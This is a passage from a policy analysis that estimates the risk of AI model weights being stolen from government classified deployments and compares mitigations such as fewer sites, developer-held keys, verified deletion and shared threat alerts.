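A short test adds little risk if the copy is actually deleted afterwards. At q = 1% a year, the risk is about 0.08% for 30 days of exposure and about 0.25% for 90 days, but 4.9% for a copy that stays on the network for five years. Deleting the file when the test ends therefore matters much more than how long the test officially lasts.

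VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This confirms that the government has considerable influence over models before release, but not that it holds their weights, since the NSA could have examined all of the models on the companies' own servers.

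In June 2025 two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) in the U.S. House. It would require the NSA to write a plan for defending advanced AI against theft, including a description of a hypothetical project to build such systems "in a highly secure governmental environment". The bill would require only a study and authorises no regulation. A Senate version followed in November, and AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) listed it as proposed but not enacted.

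| Proposal or programme | Moves the weights? | Adds a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Nevo's emergency facilities | Yes, if the developer deletes its own copies | Yes, if it keeps them |
| Nevo's shared technology and test attacks | No | No |
| AI Security Readiness Act | No, but it asks the NSA to study building models in a government facility | No |
| Just Security's call to protect the labs | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
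| Executive Order 14409 | No | Only if "access" includes the weights |
| NSA access to "all the models" | No | Only if the model runs in a government environment |
| CAISI testing | No | Not disclosed |
| Independent examiners inside companies | No | No |

### Four measures compared

A developer and an agency that still want a classified deployment can change its effect on the risk of theft. The next table starts from the case with four classified sites, where the total is 13.5%, and applies one measure at a time. The effect sizes are again illustrative.

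| Measure | Assumed effect | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer sites | One classified site instead of four | 10.9% |
| Keys held by the developer | q halves at each site | 11.8% |
| Verified deletion | Each copy exists for six months instead of twelve | 11.8% |
| Shared alerts | p falls from 10% to 8% | 11.6% |
| All four together | One site, q = 0.25%, p = 8% | 8.2% |

Only shared alerts can bring the total risk of theft below 10%. The other three measures leave the commercial copies as exposed as before, so even perfect security at the classified sites would only return the total to 10%.

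Using fewer sites is the most dependable way to lower the risk of theft, since it does not rely on new hardware or on anyone's promise. It is also less convenient, because one copy can serve only one classification level and a single site could lose power during a crisis. An agency could still ask whether every region needs the model, and whether a smaller or open model would do for routine work.

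Halving q for developer-held keys may overstate their benefit if the likely thief is the custodian, which controls the hardware. But the keys can also help enforce a limit on the number of sites.

Nevo proposes regular and emergency intelligence reports on threats to AI systems, and faster clearances for the employees who need to read them. At present, the labs face most of the pressure to report. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, has told them to report incidents to the government (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government could promise to warn the labs in return, perhaps in the voluntary accord on AI safety that six companies signed at the White House in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Warnings would also limit the harm when a theft did occur, because the developer could stop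 delivering new versions to the compromised site.

Verified deletion is the hardest of the four to achieve, but even an imperfect check would catch honest mistakes such as forgotten backups. Deletion matters more as replacements become frequent. If a site receives a new version every few months and never deletes the old ones, a thief who gets in once can take them all.
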